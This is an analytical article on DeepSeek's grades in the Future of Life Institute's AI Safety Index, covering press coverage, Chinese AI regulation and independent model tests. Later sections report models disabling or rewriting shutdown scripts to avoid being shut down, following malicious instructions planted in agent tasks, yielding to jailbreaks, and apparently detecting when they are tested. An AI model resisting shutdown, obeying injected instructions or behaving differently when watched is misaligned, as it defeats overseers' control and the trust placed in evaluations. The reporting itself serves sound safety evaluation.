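Those two companies still scored 0.88 and 0.87, almost twice DeepSeek's score. Both got a C- in current harms, and the reviewers gave them some credit in safety frameworks for having dedicated safety teams. FLI also listed recent progress at both, such as Alibaba Cloud's openness about its models' tendency to misbehave, but listed none at DeepSeek.

DeepSeek again did not answer the survey. Five of the nine companies did, and in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Max Tegmark described this as a sign "that they care". Alibaba Cloud didn't answer either, but still passed with a D-.

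### Safety publications since July 2025

DeepSeek had still not published a safety framework by 3 June 2026, when FLI finished collecting evidence. FLI also found no published evaluations of whether V4 could help with biological or chemical weapons or with cyberattacks. The safety material that accompanied the *Nature* paper was about R1, not V4.

A framework would probably have made a large difference to DeepSeek's July 2026 grade. Meta's framework earned a C-, worth at least 1.7 points in that domain. With a C- there, DeepSeek's overall score would have been between about 0.64 and 0.80, depending on how much credit it already had in the domain. A D- requires at least 0.70.

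## How the press reported the Chinese companies' grades, and whether the comparison is fair

Most news reports treated DeepSeek as one of several companies with bad grades, and some barely mentioned it. The two least accurate reports, both from December 2025, contrasted Chinese companies with American ones.

### Headlines and groupings

FLI's own announcement in July 2025 was mainly about US companies. The headline of Hardin (2025), *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, named the companies in second and third place. The failing grades of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI appeared well down the page, just before a warning that the Index rewards practices less common in Chinese companies.

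In December 2025, Fortune named DeepSeek in a headline together with Meta and xAI. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) was about existential safety, where all three companies got an F. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also got an F, but Fortune left them out of the headline, perhaps because fewer of its readers know them. Kulp did not group the companies by country or mention that the method might disadvantage Chinese ones.

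Other outlets gave DeepSeek less attention that month. NBC News' *Leading AI companies' safety practices are falling short, new report says* mentioned DeepSeek because the company had just released a model that seemed to match Google's Gemini 3 in several areas. The Los Angeles Times listed Meta and xAI before the "Chinese firms" among the companies with a D, although Z.ai had scored slightly higher than Meta.

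Two reports contrasted the countries more sharply, and both contained errors. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, OpenAI Lead New AI Safety Index* (2025) reported in its headline that the "Chinese rivals" DeepSeek and Zhipu had an F, but both had a D. The headline used the old name and grade of Zhipu, now Z.ai, so the writer may have taken them from the July edition. The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* (2025) reported that Chinese companies had the lowest overall grades. That was true of DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud but not of Z.ai, and less than 0.2 points separated the five lowest companies.

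By July 2026 the press had mostly stopped contrasting US and Chinese companies. Axios reported one failing company each from the US, China and Europe, and eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also listed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral together. FLI encouraged this reading by calling inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". That claim is only partly right. One of the five US companies failed, as did one of the three Chinese companies and the only European one. But no Chinese company scored above a D-, while four of the five US companies got at least a D+.

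Neither Fortune nor Axios printed a comment from DeepSeek, though Axios printed one from Mistral. The Future of Life Institute names eight outlets that covered the Index, none of them Chinese.

### FLI's caveat

In its July 2025 report, FLI called its own method "rather Western-centric" and said this might lower the scores of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. It gave two main reasons:

- The Index rewards companies for regulating themselves and sharing information, which FLI considers much less usual in Chinese corporate culture.
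- China already regulates generative AI, so companies there have less reason to set their own rules.

FLI added that it might have missed or misjudged documents in Chinese, and that several indicators hardly apply to Chinese companies.

FLI left the caveat out of the limitations sections of the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, after it had started giving reviewers summaries of Chinese regulation. FLI still warns in an appendix to the July 2026 report that it is "challenging to provide a fair comparison" between Chinese and US companies, but few journalists are likely to have read that far. This may be why neither Kulp nor Axios mentioned the caveat.

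The first reason can be tested roughly by leaving out the two domains that depend most on publication, safety frameworks and information sharing. In July 2025 the average of the other four would have been:

| Company | All six domains | Without the two |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 0.55 (F) |
| Zhipu AI | 0.62 (F) | 0.68 (F) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 0.96 (D-) |
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.50 (C+) |

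The gap between DeepSeek and Meta shrinks from 0.69 to 0.41, so the emphasis on disclosure did put DeepSeek at some disadvantage. But DeepSeek still fails and comes last of the four. The test is imperfect, because risk assessment and governance scores also depend on what a company publishes. In December, the same change would have lowered DeepSeek's score from 1.02 to 0.95, because information sharing was its best domain by then.

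### What Chinese law requires

The second reason holds for only some of the Index's indicators. Chinese law requires companies to meet those, but not the ones that lowered DeepSeek's grade most.

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, from 2023. Together with related rules, they require companies that offer AI services to the public to:

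- pass a security assessment before launch
- file details of their algorithms with the authorities
- keep records of where training data came from
- make their models refuse certain requests
- label AI-generated content

Companies must also report incidents to the government. According to FLI, penalties can include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service, removal from app stores and criminal charges. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to do the security assessment. It is officially voluntary, but regulators refer to it when judging whether a company has met its legal duties, so in practice companies have to follow it.

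In 2025, these obligations were stricter than anything comparable in the US. FLI accepts that they give Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" on some indicators. But the results of a security assessment go to the authorities, so outsiders can't tell how well a model did.

The rules also contain little about the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system. FLI noted in its July 2025 grading sheets that the draft security standard at the time no longer mentioned them. A year later, FLI still found no national regulation or standard in China that explicitly addressed these risks.

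Some documents without legal force go further. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 asks developers to test regularly for loss of control and warns about models' knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Future of Life Institute takes it as a sign that national standards will follow. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons among the dangerous abilities of large models, but requires tests only for cyberattacks. It is unclear whether the standard would apply to DeepSeek, which is based in Zhejiang province.

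Chinese regulation therefore can't excuse DeepSeek's zeros in risk assessment and existential safety. A company could comply fully with Chinese law without ever testing whether its model helps people make a biological weapon. Because China's binding rules mostly concern other risks, FLI can consistently call for binding rules even though two of the lowest-scoring companies in July 2025 were Chinese.

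FLI's contrast between the countries has also weakened. In July 2025 it could say that the US had no such regulation, but its July 2026 sheets cite laws in California, New York and Illinois that require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. US law is thus moving towards requiring disclosures that DeepSeek has not made.

In July 2026, FLI criticised DeepSeek because its rating mostly reflected regulation rather than its own initiative. The same report noted that five companies had published or updated their safety frameworks "as US/EU compliance deadlines near", and four of the five got a C- or better for them. A fair comparison would give companies the same credit for obeying the law in China as elsewhere. The inconsistency probably had little effect on DeepSeek's grade, since the reviewers had so little else to credit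 it for.

### Voluntary commitments, and the comparison with Z.ai

In December 2024, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies signed AI safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. In July 2026, FLI's reviewers gave companies without a safety framework a little credit for signing such commitments, but one reviewer dismissed them as "generic and used only as a reference".

Z.ai is a better test of the caveat than any US company because it works under the same national rules as DeepSeek and has also released its models' weights. Unlike DeepSeek, it answered the survey every time.

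| Edition | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 0.62 (F) | 0.37 (F) | 0.25 |
| December 2025 | 1.12 (D) | 1.02 (D) | 0.10 |
| July 2026 | 0.88 (D-) | 0.47 (F) | 0.41 |

A bias against Chinese companies in general can't explain these differences. In December, Z.ai was the only company in the Index that let outside testers publish their results without censorship. It scored 1.50 in risk assessment, ahead of Meta and xAI, which each scored 1.18. A Chinese company can evidently do fairly well on the kind of openness FLI looks for, at least compared with the weaker US companies.

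Z.ai cooperated but still failed in July 2025, and it has never scored above a D. Comparing it with DeepSeek can't show how much of the gap between Z.ai and Anthropic comes from a Western-centric method.

### Other measurements of DeepSeek

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only disclosure. A company gets one point for each indicator if it has published the relevant information. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek earned four points on the first 15 indicators, which all concern training data. It earned two for explaining where its synthetic data came from and why it used such data, and two for describing how and why it filters data.

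DeepSeek got zeros for its public datasets, its licensed data and the working conditions of people who label data. It also got a zero for not naming its web crawler, the program that collects pages from the internet. Someone had asked on DeepSeek's GitHub page what the crawler was called and got no answer.

These results support FLI's low grades for information sharing, because DeepSeek publishes its models but reveals little about what went into them. The results don't show whether DeepSeek's models are safe. They also can't settle whether the comparison is fair to Chinese companies, because Stanford, like FLI, rewards companies for what they publish.

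The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tested the models themselves. In autumn 2025 it compared R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with four US models on 19 benchmarks. The updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the US models. As an agent, the updated R1 was on average 12 times as likely as the US models to follow malicious instructions planted in its task.

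The center is part of the US government, which sees China as its main rival in AI, so the center had an interest in DeepSeek doing badly. But the finding agrees with Cisco's test of the original R1, and the gap is too large to be explained by emphasis. The finding fits DeepSeek's July 2025 score of 0.85 for current harms better than its December score of 1.67.

Two Chinese groups, which have no obvious reason to be biased against a Chinese company, have since tested newer DeepSeek models. In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek had released that month. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including one on blackmail. But after being warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled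 the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The other evaluation is more relevant to the Index because DeepSeek commissioned it. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares V4 Pro with its predecessor and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot AI and OpenAI in five areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI, which monitors the risks of advanced models in China, found that V4 Pro was less dangerous than the leading models in all five areas and much safer than its predecessor. Still, V4 Pro beat human baselines on some biology tests and could help users find and exploit software flaws.

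Concordia says that its fee did not depend on the findings and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto them. This may not fully satisfy FLI's reviewers, who have criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind for paying their outside testers. Both Chinese groups also found that the models often seemed to detect when they were being tested, so they may behave differently in normal use.

Even so, this is the kind of evidence FLI had found missing in every edition. It came out in November 2026, too late for the July grades. It weakens the idea that Chinese corporate culture rules out such disclosure.

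### Does the Index penalise open-weight models?

Mistral, which came last in July 2026, objected that the Index puts open models at a disadvantage. It told Axios that businesses using its models can build in the safety controls they need. It also argued that a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that models open to independent scrutiny guard against it. The argument applies equally to DeepSeek.

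The reviewers worry that users can also remove safety controls, and one indicator under current harms covers whether a company makes this difficult. In December 2025, FLI advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights but gave DeepSeek no such advice.

This indicator can't account for DeepSeek's F by itself. Current harms had nine indicators in July 2026. If reviewers weighed them equally, going from an F to an A on this one would have added 4.0 ÷ 9 ÷ 6, or about 0.07 points, to DeepSeek's overall score, raising it to 0.54, still an F. Reviewers may have counted open weights more heavily, but DeepSeek would have needed another 0.23 points to pass.

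Concordia AI's results support part of each side's case. It tested V4 Pro with and without guardrails, which are extra protections around a model. Jailbreaks that adapt to the model's defences lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, most for biological risks. With guardrails, the model also rewrote scripts to avoid being shut down in 12% of relevant cases, down from 40%.

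A hospital or bank that adds good guardrails can make an open model much safer, as Mistral argues. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon will run the model without guardrails. The reviewers' objection is strongest for such deliberate misuse, and it will matter more as open-weight models become more capable.
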